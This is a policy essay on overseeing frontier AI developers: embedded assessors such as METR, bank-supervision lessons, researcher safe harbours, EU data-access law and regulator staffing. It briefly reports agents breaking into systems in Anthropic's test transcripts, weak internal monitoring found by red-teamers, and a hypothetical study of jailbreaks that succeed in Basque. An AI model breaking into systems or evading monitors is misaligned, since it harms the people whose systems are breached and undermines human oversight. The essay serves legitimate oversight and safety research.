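| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | risks, incidents and company practices | a separate agreed task for each organisation |
| Duration | continuing, on Anthropic's pledge | Apollo four months, Transluce six weeks; further work needs a new agreement |
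| Contact with staff | much as a colleague would have | Apollo: approved staff; others only after involving OpenAI |
| Publication | Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | narrow categories fixed in advance | confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion |
| Comment on redactions | METR may say whether they were justified | Apollo may explain how they affect its conclusions |

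Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded assessment yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

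The limits on scope matter more than the missing Slack account. In Amodei's essay, the assessors' first job was to verify that a company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Mowshowitz points out that none of OpenAI's four tasks includes this. METR had proposed a broad survey of misalignment, but OpenAI's first phase covers only one training run. An assessment is much easier on a company that sets its scope, just as a bank examination would be if the bank chose which loans the examiners could see.

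Apollo also can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule protects the company against gossip, but a supervisor learns most from the conversations that managers would rather not confirm. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed say the structure makes it easy for the company to hide things. They have a grievance, which is a reason to discount their view somewhat. But OpenAI reportedly dismissed them for improperly sharing information during an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not that was fair, their former colleagues may now hesitate to talk to an assessor.

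OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. It has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will struggle to check whether it keeps that promise, since unfavourable evidence about a training method may also be a trade secret.

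METR is more financially independent of developers than an IVO funded by its clients' fees would be. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR relies on donations and accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although developers supply model access and computing tokens. In August, METR announced about $71 million in funding commitments from the previous six months. Goodfire looks more like a contractor. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying the company for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire turned the idea down.

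METR still depends on the developers for access, without which it would have much less to study. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, adds that some METR staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, which METR discloses, and that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges's most important objection is that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The terms came out a month after Gyges wrote this and are stronger than a sceptic might have expected, especially those on publication, but the objection still applies.

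No law requires either company to keep its assessors. OpenAI links the programme to its commitments under the voluntary September accord with the White House. A developer could make its promise firmer by writing it into the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires it to publish and follow, though it could still amend the framework later.

### What METR learned from the inside

In August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report on Mythos 5 and an unreleased model it was using internally. The company raised its rating of misalignment risk (the risk of behaviour that goes against what people intended) from "very low" to "low", according to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」*. METR then reviewed the misalignment section. The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and did not yet have employee-like access (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of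 the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it did neither.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the company's safeguards or alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of what Anthropic would need to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.

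Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a single case, but it shows that redactions can give readers more confidence in a safeguard than the full evidence would.

A risk that is low because AI capabilities are limited may not stay low for long. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on about 11 weeks of internal data and interviews with employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. The speed-up could be smaller on messier work.

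METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself. A bank examiner who disagreed with a bank on such a point could give it a worse rating, with legal consequences, whereas METR could only publish its disagreement and hope that Anthropic would take it seriously.

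Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the decision in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check but argued that the full details would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but it doesn't justify keeping it from a public authority. In banking, a public authority receives the full file.

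Preparing for outside scrutiny can also help companies find problems themselves. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Anthropic searched roughly 141,000 test transcripts of its own agents and found three break-ins. It found a fourth only in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, because its original search had missed a set of them (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

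Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude reviewed. Six people each reading one transcript a minute, eight hours a day, five days a week, would have needed more than 12 years to read the flagged transcripts. A resident team therefore has to rely on AI for most of its reading, and it needs a way to check the AI, particularly if the model comes from the company under examination.

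METR's staff have also tested the companies' internal monitoring systems. In three-week exercises at Anthropic, announced in March, and at OpenAI, announced in October, testers found new vulnerabilities in both. In May, METR judged that a section of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* later covered the changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to the public version. An assessor without legal power can therefore get a company to revise a document, but nothing so far shows that it can get a company to delay a model.

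### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank is a useful test of the analogy because its examiners had the legal powers that METR lacks. The bank lent to technology companies and roughly tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 its customers withdrew about $42 billion, and regulators closed it the next day.

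Seven weeks later the Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. The examiners had found many of the problems:

- In November 2021 they issued six findings on how the bank managed its liquidity, its ability to meet withdrawals.
- In May 2022 they criticised its board and its risk management.
- In August 2022 they downgraded its management and began work on a memorandum of understanding.
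- In November 2022 they issued a finding on how it measured interest-rate risk, a weakness they had noticed in earlier examinations.
- When the bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, and the memorandum was still unfinished.

The review concluded that the examiners had not fully grasped how vulnerable the bank was or done enough to make it fix the problems they found. They had spent too long collecting further evidence and seeking agreement among themselves. Barr also blamed the looser rules that followed a 2018 law, and a change in policy under which staff felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. Barr had taken over supervision in July 2022 and had an interest in blaming earlier policies, so his criticism of them deserves some caution, though the unfinished memorandum is harder to dismiss.

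The failure of Silicon Valley Bank shows that supervisors can have access, expertise and legal powers and still not act in time, because their discretion over how to respond allows them to wait. This one case doesn't show that supervision usually fails, since its successes, such as an examiner persuading a bank to fix a weakness, usually go unnoticed.

Waiting would be more dangerous in AI. The examiners spent about seven months on their memorandum. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 and GPT-6 Sol in September, so a warning that took that long could easily describe a model the company had already replaced.

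A law could limit supervisors' discretion to wait without limiting their other discretion. Suppose a supervisor finds on 1 March that a developer's monitoring misses agents that communicate with one another, and gives the company until 31 March to fix it. If the fault remains on 1 April, the case would automatically go to a more senior official, who would have a week to take the next step or explain in writing why not. Examiners might respond by recording fewer findings to avoid the paperwork. An inspector general could check for this by comparing the examiners' notes with the findings they issued.

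### What an embedded assessor still lacks

Rosenbacke and colleagues write that independent evaluators can observe and warn but cannot stop anything. They point out that bank supervision began as an agreement among the banks themselves and only later became binding by law. On that view, the arrangements of late 2026 could be an early stage of a stronger system, provided that legislators don't treat them as the finished one.

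An assessor backed by a public authority would have a right to stay in the company. METR can publish an unwelcome finding about Anthropic today, but it has to consider whether Anthropic will still let it work there next year. The authority could also decide what the assessor examines, so a company could not limit the work to one training run.

Employees would also have more reason to tell the truth. Knowingly lying to a federal bank examiner about something material is a crime, whereas an employee who misleads METR risks embarrassment and perhaps a breach of contract. But staff may speak more freely to someone who can't punish the company, and some of that candour would probably disappear. Bank supervisors preserve part of it by keeping what they learn confidential. They can do this because they have other ways to apply pressure. METR has almost none besides publication, so redactions damage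 a private assessor's work much more than an examiner's.

The most important gap is the lack of intermediate steps between discussing a problem with a company and ordering a shutdown. An assessor who finds weak monitoring can recommend a repair, but the company can agree, delay or refuse. An IVO under the FRONTIER Act would be in much the same position until the weakness became an emergency. Congress could fill that gap by letting the Under Secretary adopt an assessor's finding, set a deadline for the repair and impose a daily penalty if the company misses it. Private experts could still do most of the assessment work, which would help a government with few specialists of its own.

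A public supervisor could also use what it learns at one company to check another. To protect trade secrets, Anthropic's METR team is walled off even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects, so it can't simply warn OpenAI about a fault it finds. A supervisor with access to both companies could ask OpenAI to check for the same fault without saying where it first appeared. METR has tried something close to this by agreement. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models. But participation was voluntary, so a developer with something to hide could have declined.

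Finally, someone has to be accountable for a failure to act. If METR missed a disaster at Anthropic, its reputation would suffer and Congress could demand its files and testimony, but it would not have breached a public duty, because no law makes it responsible for supervising the company. The Federal Reserve, by contrast, was legally responsible for supervising Silicon Valley Bank. After the bank collapsed, the Fed released confidential examination records along with its review, and Congress publicly questioned Michael Barr, the Fed's vice chair for supervision, about them.

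## Access for independent researchers

Oversight needs independent researchers, mostly at universities and nonprofits, as well as the embedded assessors chosen by developers and the supervisors chosen by governments. Independent researchers ask questions that companies and officials overlook. For example, AISI concentrates on severe risks such as hacking and biological weapons, so a linguist who suspects that a chatbot is less safe in a language with few speakers will probably have to investigate without its help.

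Independent researchers can also check official findings. In June 2026, for example, a university team with access to the Amazon report could have repeated the test that Anthropic ran to dispute the restrictions on Fable 5. Universities also train the people whom AISI, the EU's AI Office and future IVOs will want to hire.

Independent researchers can still be wrong. Academics gain from surprising results, and some hope for grants or jobs from the developers they study. But their biases differ from those of companies and ministers, and rival researchers are keen to find their mistakes.

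Suppose a team at a Spanish university wants to know whether ChatGPT's safeguards fail more often in Basque than in English. It writes 500 dangerous requests in each language and counts the refusals. If ChatGPT refuses 98% of them in English and 90% in Basque, it will have answered 10 requests in English and 50 in Basque, a gap too large to blame on chance. A full study would need four kinds of help:

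| Need | What the team would learn | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Permission to test | how often the safeguards fail | the developer |
| Deeper model access | whether the fault lies in the model or in a filter around it | the developer |
| Data on real use | how often people meet the fault in practice | the developer, if a regulator requires it |
| Computing power | whether open-weight models share the fault, and what repairs it | public computing programmes |

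### Permission to test

The team could start at once with an ordinary account, but hundreds of requests for dangerous help would look criminal. If OpenAI suspended the account after 50 requests in each language, the team would expect about one failure in English and five in Basque, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the talk *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, Longpre describes researchers who fear losing their accounts, and perhaps their chance of a job at the company, if they break its terms of service.

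The usual way to protect independent researchers is a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or suspend those who follow set rules. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre et al., 2024) introduced the idea to AI and called on developers to make two voluntary commitments. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith research in the public interest from lawsuits if the researchers followed established practice for disclosing security flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Researchers need both, because a developer that only promised not to sue could still cut off their access.

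Longpre and colleagues' most important condition is that the company must not be the only judge of whether research was done in good faith, as Meta and Anthropic were under their policies at the time. A company with that power could decide that an embarrassing study was in bad faith. Brundage and colleagues also oppose blanket immunity. They would protect testing done under rules disclosed in advance, and would require researchers to show that they had followed those rules if a dispute arose. They point out that a company can act before any law is passed by publishing its permission to test, a channel for reporting problems and a promise not to retaliate.

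Adoption has been slow. A year after the proposal, Klyman, Longpre and colleagues (2025) found in *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* that no major developer offered comprehensive protection and that company policies often discouraged outside testing. In January 2026, HackerOne, a firm that connects companies with people who find security flaws, announced a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). HackerOne's customers can adopt it, according to MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems*, but it doesn't protect people who test the systems of a company that hasn't. There is little sign so far that the leading developers have adopted it.

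American law only partly protects independent researchers. In 2022 the Justice Department announced that it would no longer seek charges under the main federal hacking statute for good-faith security research, according to CyberScoop. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing researchers or closing their accounts, and it's unclear whether a study of a model's refusals in Basque counts as security research. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on reporting flaws in AI systems, describes the copyright exemptions for research on protected systems as limited. California's SB 53 protects certain employees who report dangers, but not outside academics.

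### Company programmes and the right to publish

If the team confirms that the safeguards are weaker in Basque, it will want to know why. The model may have learned to refuse mainly from English examples, or it may refuse equally well in both languages while a separate filter misses the Basque requests. To find out which explanation is right, the team needs to test the model without the filter. For a closed model, only the developer can arrange that.

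Developers give independent researchers access through programmes whose participants the developers select. Longpre objects that this excludes some groups and discourages work on certain problems. Researchers who hope for a place next year may avoid topics a developer might dislike, even if it has never openly rejected a critic.

A developer that controls publication can also make the public evidence misleading, even if every published study is honest. Suppose ten teams study a developer's safeguards, three find serious faults, and the developer blocks those three papers. Readers will see only the seven reassuring studies. Even professional evaluators such as SecureBio and Transluce have accepted limits on what they publish, and a university department usually has less bargaining power.

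A fairer contract would let the developer read a paper before publication, correct errors and ask for the removal of secrets that fall into categories defined at the start. The researchers could publish after, say, 60 days, even if the company disliked the conclusion or had not fixed the fault. An outside committee could also choose the participants, and the company could object only on stated security grounds.

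Government agreements with developers don't fill this gap, because they support AISI's and CAISI's own testing. The Basque team could ask AISI to take up its question, but that would depend on the institute's priorities and the developer's consent.

### Data on real use under the Digital Services Act

Laboratory tests can't show how many people ask ChatGPT for dangerous help in Basque, or how often they get it. OpenAI has records that could show this. The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a right to request such data from platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU.

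Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026, the first time it had done so for an AI chatbot. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act*.

Article 40 of the DSA gives researchers two ways to request data. For data that anyone can see on a service, they apply directly to the company. For internal data, they apply to a national regulator, which vets them and, if they qualify, sends the company a binding request. The regulator in the country where the company has its EU base decides. For ChatGPT and most of the large platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator. The Basque team could apply through the Spanish regulator instead, but the Spanish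 regulator would only give an opinion.

*Article 40 DSA* (2025), guidance from the Irish regulator Coimisiún na Meán, lists what applicants must show. They must belong to a research organisation, which can include a civil society group that does scientific research. They must be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, and be able to protect the data. They must also need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU or a company's measures against one. Finally, they must commit to publishing their results free of charge, whereas a company's own access programme may let the company decide whether researchers can publish.

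Researchers can request any type of data that meets these conditions. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which sets out the procedure, gives examples such as records of content moderation and the results of experiments on new features. Each company must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may ask for things that aren't in it. The company must also explain how to read the data and may not restrict the software that researchers use to analyse it.

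A company can ask the regulator to amend a data request only if it doesn't have the data or if handing it over would seriously endanger security or confidential information, especially trade secrets. Commercial interests may justify tighter conditions but not an automatic refusal. If the company disagrees with the regulator's answer, it can propose mediation at its own expense. The regulator may decline, and either side can go to court.

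If the Basque team applied on 4 January 2027, a disputed request might go as follows:

- By about the end of April, 80 working days later, the Irish regulator sends OpenAI a request or rejects the application, unless it needs more time.
- By mid-May, OpenAI asks for an amendment.
- By the end of May, the regulator decides.
- By early September, mediation ends, if the regulator agreed to it.

By then OpenAI may well have replaced the model. The team could still learn how the old safeguards worked, which would help it judge whether the company monitors small languages properly, but the results might no longer apply to the current product.

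The request could also fail because the designation rests on ChatGPT's search function, and someone who asks for dangerous help may get an answer without any web search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but acknowledges that the question is open. If OpenAI successfully argued that the chat function doesn't count, the team might get data only on Basque web searches.

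### What the first requests produced

The law professor Catalina Goanta, the computer scientist Adriana Iamnitchi and a colleague applied for TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) recount in *If at first you don't succeed* that the Irish regulator rejected the request in February 2026 on five of seven points. The regulator found, for instance, that they hadn't justified the amount of data they requested or shown that they could keep it secure.

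Goanta and Iamnitchi also failed to prove that they were researchers, although they worked full time at two Dutch universities, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán. The Basque team could make the same mistake with its Spanish employment contracts, since the regulator's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* requires documents in English or Irish. Goanta and Iamnitchi blame themselves for much of this, though they applied before the regulators published their guidance. They now describe the application as a legal procedure that a university's lawyers and security staff should help prepare. Two members of their team had taken part in a pilot of the system, so a department without that experience or those lawyers would probably find applying even harder.

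The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. The ordinary deadline of 80 working days had passed for all 49 by mid-September. Katrin Weller of the German research institute GESIS told a conference on 16 September that regulators had still approved none, according to Bruns's notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026). Her count suggests that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch, which had applied in the first week of the scheme, was still waiting, although Vermeulen and Lemoine had written earlier that month that it was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews.

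The route for public data has existed since 2023 and has produced more results. X accepted only 4.7% of requests, and in December 2025 the Commission fined it €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data* (Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering, 2026) reports that on 17 February 2026 a Berlin court ordered X to give the nonprofit Democracy Reporting International free access to public data for a study ahead of Hungary's election. The court confirmed that researchers can sue in the country where they are based. The nonprofit had lost an earlier case because it waited too long to go to court, so researchers need lawyers who can act quickly even when their right to the data is clear.

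In July the Commission accepted X's promises to provide free access to generous volumes of data, shorten its vetting and state in its terms that eligible researchers may collect public data automatically. In *X's Data Access Remedies*, Samuel (2026) doubts that the change will last and notes that the Commission disclosed little about how the new vetting will work. By contrast, TikTok approved about three quarters of the applications it received, according to Bruns.

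The X decision may matter for testing chatbots too. According to *Digital Services Act*, an article at the German site netzpolitik.org, the Commission treats a wait of more than two months as undue delay and holds that eligible researchers need no prior approval to collect public data automatically. If the same applied to ChatGPT's answers, the Basque team would have much of a legal safe harbour from January. But unlike a post on X, a ChatGPT answer exists only because someone asked for it, and normally only that person sees it. OpenAI could argue that such answers aren't public data, or that the DSA lets researchers collect answers but not attack safeguards to produce them.

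### Computing power

The team needs nobody's permission to run its 1,000 requests on an open-weight model. It could also retrain the model on Basque refusals and see whether the fault disappears, which OpenAI would be unlikely to let an outsider do with ChatGPT. Retraining requires chips, which universities often can't afford in large numbers.

The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which the National Science Foundation (NSF) launched as a pilot in January 2024. NSF reports more than 800 research projects and more than 25 private partners, including Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft (Government Executive, 2026). In September 2026 NSF made the programme's operations permanent with a new centre, led by the San Diego Supercomputer Center. The award is $35 million over five years and pays for a single portal, training and user support (Bruch,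 2026, *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*). Researchers apply for computing time through a monthly cycle rather than a grant competition (Granted AI, *NSF Just Made the NAIRR Permanent*).

Granted AI puts the combined capacity at about 3.77 exaflops, or 3.77 × 10^18 operations a second. At full speed, the whole system would need about 307 days to perform the 10^26 operations that define a frontier model in American law. The UC CalCompute Coalition, a group that campaigns for public computing in California, estimates that this capacity equals about 5,000 Nvidia H100 chips. If the roughly 900 teams and educators that have used the pilot shared it equally at the same time, each would have fewer than six chips. That is enough to test and adjust many open-weight models, but not to train a competitor to ChatGPT.

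SB 53 provides for a Californian equivalent, CalCompute, preferably within the University of California. A 14-member consortium is supposed to plan it and report by 1 January 2027, but only if money is appropriated, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. In May 2026 the UC CalCompute Coalition said that the consortium could not form until the money came. CalCompute therefore had no computers to offer, and the consortium may not have formed. A private group has sought donations to write the report itself, according to Manifund's *CalCompute framework report research funding*.

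Europe has spent far more. By the coalition's figures, the EU's supercomputing programme, EuroHPC, has a budget of €7 billion for 2021 to 2027, includes 15 "AI factories" and gives researchers free access, while Britain has put £300 million into its own AI Research Resource. The Spanish team would apply to EuroHPC. This is probably the easiest of its four requests. But results from an open-weight model can't prove that ChatGPT has the same fault, only that the fault is plausible and how a developer might fix it.

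Public computing also depends partly on the industry that researchers want to examine. NAIRR's partners contribute resources, and a company could stop contributing if it disliked the research. Public programmes could replace spare chips fairly easily, but not access to a particular closed model. They could reduce this risk by buying credits for closed models at the ordinary price and distributing the credits to researchers, who would still need protection from having their access suspended.

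### Privacy, secrets and misuse

Companies have some good reasons to be wary of researchers. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and crimes, and in a small language community readers may be able to tell who wrote a conversation even without a name. The Cambridge Analytica scandal began when an academic collected data on millions of Facebook users and passed it to a political consultancy. Anyone with a translation program could also use a researcher's list of Basque requests that defeat ChatGPT's safeguards.

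The Basque team could avoid most of the privacy problem by asking only for monthly counts of blocked and answered requests. But OpenAI would probably produce those counts with an automatic classifier, and if the classifier works poorly in Basque, it will miss the failures the team is looking for. The team has to analyse some real conversations itself to find them.

A secure processing environment would let the research team analyze the conversations without taking them away. The conversations stay on a controlled computer, where the researchers log in, run their own analysis and leave with tables of results. Under the EU procedure, the Irish regulator can require such an environment. Its operator must limit each researcher to the approved data, keep logs and provide enough computing power for the project. Either OpenAI or a third party can run it, but a third party would be better for a study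 of safeguards, because OpenAI could otherwise follow the team's work in the logs.

The arrangement makes the results hard to check. Researchers are not allowed to show the data to a journal's reviewers, and a second team would have to apply separately and perhaps wait another 80 working days. Regulators could shorten the wait by approving the second team in advance and letting it rerun the first team's analysis in the same environment.

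The regulator or an outside operator should inspect what leaves the environment, using categories agreed at the start, in case a table identifies a person or reveals a trade secret. If the developer did this without limits, it would regain the veto that the law was meant to remove. The team can guard against misuse by publishing failure rates and a few harmless examples, and by giving OpenAI the requests that worked some weeks before publication.

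The same design could give academics deeper access to closed models. A third party could host an unfiltered copy and let approved teams test it and study its internal workings without the weights leaving the machine. No one has tested whether researchers could demand this under Article 40, and OpenAI would surely object that a model's weights are its most valuable trade secret. A voluntary scheme could begin with models that developers have retired. Theft of these models would harm the companies less, and flaws in their training, such as in how they were taught to refuse requests in Basque, may well persist in newer models.

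## Staff, money and independence in public authorities

A researcher's legal right to a company's data is of little use until a regulator has someone free to read the application. Larger powers also depend on staff. An authority with the legal power to test a developer's models still needs people who can design the tests, recognise a suspicious result and defend it against the company's own experts. Britain's AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported evaluating 16 models in its first year, using test suites that took thousands of hours to build (5,000 hours is about three people's work for a year).

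### The EU AI Office

Of the European, British and American bodies that test frontier models, only the EU's AI Office can compel a developer to cooperate. The office had 145 staff in July, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety, according to a Commission official cited in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). Other counts of the safety specialists are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the evaluation unit at 36 people, and *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a New York Times figure of about 40 in late September. In October, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (The New Indian Express) put the whole office at around 125. The lower figure could reflect departures or only a different way of counting.

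Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* reports that about 35 people oversee the most powerful models and that the job will probably need more than 150. According to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026), eight think tanks have asked the Commission for 160 by 2030. The figure of 35 comes from Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants active enforcement, and it probably overstates the shortage. Enforcement needs lawyers as well as testers, and the compliance and safety teams together have 72 people, about half of the 150. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, which depend on the EU's 2027 budget. If all of them went to those two teams, the total would be 110.

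Whether 38 safety specialists are enough depends on their other duties. Suppose that evaluating a model takes six specialists eight weeks. If 30 of the 38 did nothing else, they could evaluate about 32 models a year, enough for eight developers with four releases each. But staff also have to read risk reports and investigate incidents. As well as models, the office oversees AI systems that a developer builds on its own model, and AI built into the largest platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that by October officials were reviewing answers from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

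A small office cannot cover everything. Touzet wants it to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Dagens PS that the Commission should not spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, because headlines shouldn't determine which risks get attention.

Hiring is slow largely because EU pay competes badly with private AI salaries. EU staff rules set pay by grade and seniority, so a manager who finds an excellent tester can't simply match a developer's offer. Recruits must normally be citizens of a member state, which excludes most American and British specialists. Permanent posts usually go to people who pass a competition, which can take many months. The office can hire contract staff faster, but often only for a limited number of years. Extra posts also have to wait for the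 annual budget, so a shortage that was obvious in July 2026 may last well into 2027.

### Money and influence in London and Washington

| | EU AI Office | UK AISI | US CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | about 125 to 145, around 40 of them in AI safety | more than 100 technical staff at the end of 2025 | less than a third of AISI's |
| Yearly funding | part of the Commission's budget | roughly $80 million to $90 million | $10 million, plus $5 million from a loan |
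| Power to compel developers | yes | no | no |

The American government has renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts its budget at about one-eighth of AISI's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put it at just over one-sixth in July, but that figure includes a loan, which probably explains the difference.

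AISI and CAISI also differ in their published results. Transformer found that the safety documents for GPT-5.6, Fable and Mythos listed several vulnerabilities discovered by AISI and none from CAISI. Money is only part of the explanation, because CAISI, though small, has some of the best technical staff in Washington. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order took the model offline, but the results apparently had little influence on that decision. Nobody in the government or at the companies was legally required to consider them.

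CAISI has received $10 million in each of the last three fiscal years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House committee unanimously approved a bill, H.R. 9363, that would establish the centre in law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million but withdrew an amendment for that amount. Transformer reports that a House rule prevented the bill from exceeding $20 million.

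### What each remedy costs

Higher pay is the most direct remedy. The ordinary US federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, far less than a leading developer pays an experienced researcher. Congress already lets some financial regulators, such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, pay more. Raising 40 testers' pay by $150,000 each would cost $6 million a year, which is more than half of CAISI's regular budget but very little for a government. The raises would also annoy colleagues on the ordinary scale, and developers could still offer more. AISI's success suggests that a public body doesn't have to match private salaries if it can offer interesting work, such as studying several companies' unreleased models.

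Secondments bring in people who already know how frontier models work. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI should be able to recruit talented people for "tours of duty". But if everyone stayed for two years, the centre would lose half its staff each year, often to the companies whose models they had been testing. Someone on loan from a developer has an even clearer conflict of interest and should not handle that developer's models or its competitors'. Because there are so few frontier companies, this rule would mostly limit secondees to building general tests and training colleagues.

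Fees would make developers pay for their own oversight. The EU charges very large platforms a yearly fee under the Digital Services Act, capped at 0.05% of worldwide net income. The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose models has no equivalent. If 150 officials cost €200,000 each, including equipment, the total would be €30 million, which eight developers could cover with €3.75 million each. That is about 0.02% of a €20 billion turnover. The FRONTIER Act's registration fee is a small step in this direction. A regulator may become anxious to please the companies that fund it, so a statute should set the amount and the treasury should collect it, regardless of the regulator's decisions about the companies.

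Shared testing could spare smaller countries from building their own test suites. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) examined 24 countries' readiness and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker at technical evaluation and verifying compliance. The review relied on public information, so it measures visible arrangements better than actual skill. According to 10 Downing Street, Britain will open AISI's expertise to other countries. A country that accepts the offer saves money, but it will miss the problems AISI misses and lose its source of evidence whenever AISI loses access to a model.

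Contracting out gives authorities access to people who would never join the civil service. Arab 48 reports that Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, says the AI Office draws on a scientific panel of 60 experts. AISI has more than £15 million in grant funding for outside research. Contractors can have the same conflicts of interest as private auditors. Contracting out also can't replace a competent staff, because the authority needs enough experts of its own to commission the right work and recognize a bad report.

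Better pay should probably come first, because the other remedies all need competent officials to manage them.

### How industry can steer a regulator

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to favour the interests of the industry it regulates, which can happen without bribery or bad faith. Society for Computers & Law reports that in 2024 a House of Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of capture in AI. The committee also wanted safeguards against "inadvertent regulatory capture and groupthink", according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*.

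Lobbying is the most visible route to industry influence, and in the United States it includes election spending. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, announced in August 2025 that it had more than $100 million. It opposes a patchwork of state AI laws. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. This money is meant to influence legislators rather than officials, but legislators decide regulators' powers and budgets. The two funds want different laws, which makes it harder for the industry as a whole to capture Congress. Their spending could still leave smaller companies, and people with no financial stake in AI, with less say than either side.

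Not all lobbying aims to weaken oversight. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI may want better testing, and it may also prefer a well-funded testing body without legal powers to a regulator that has them.

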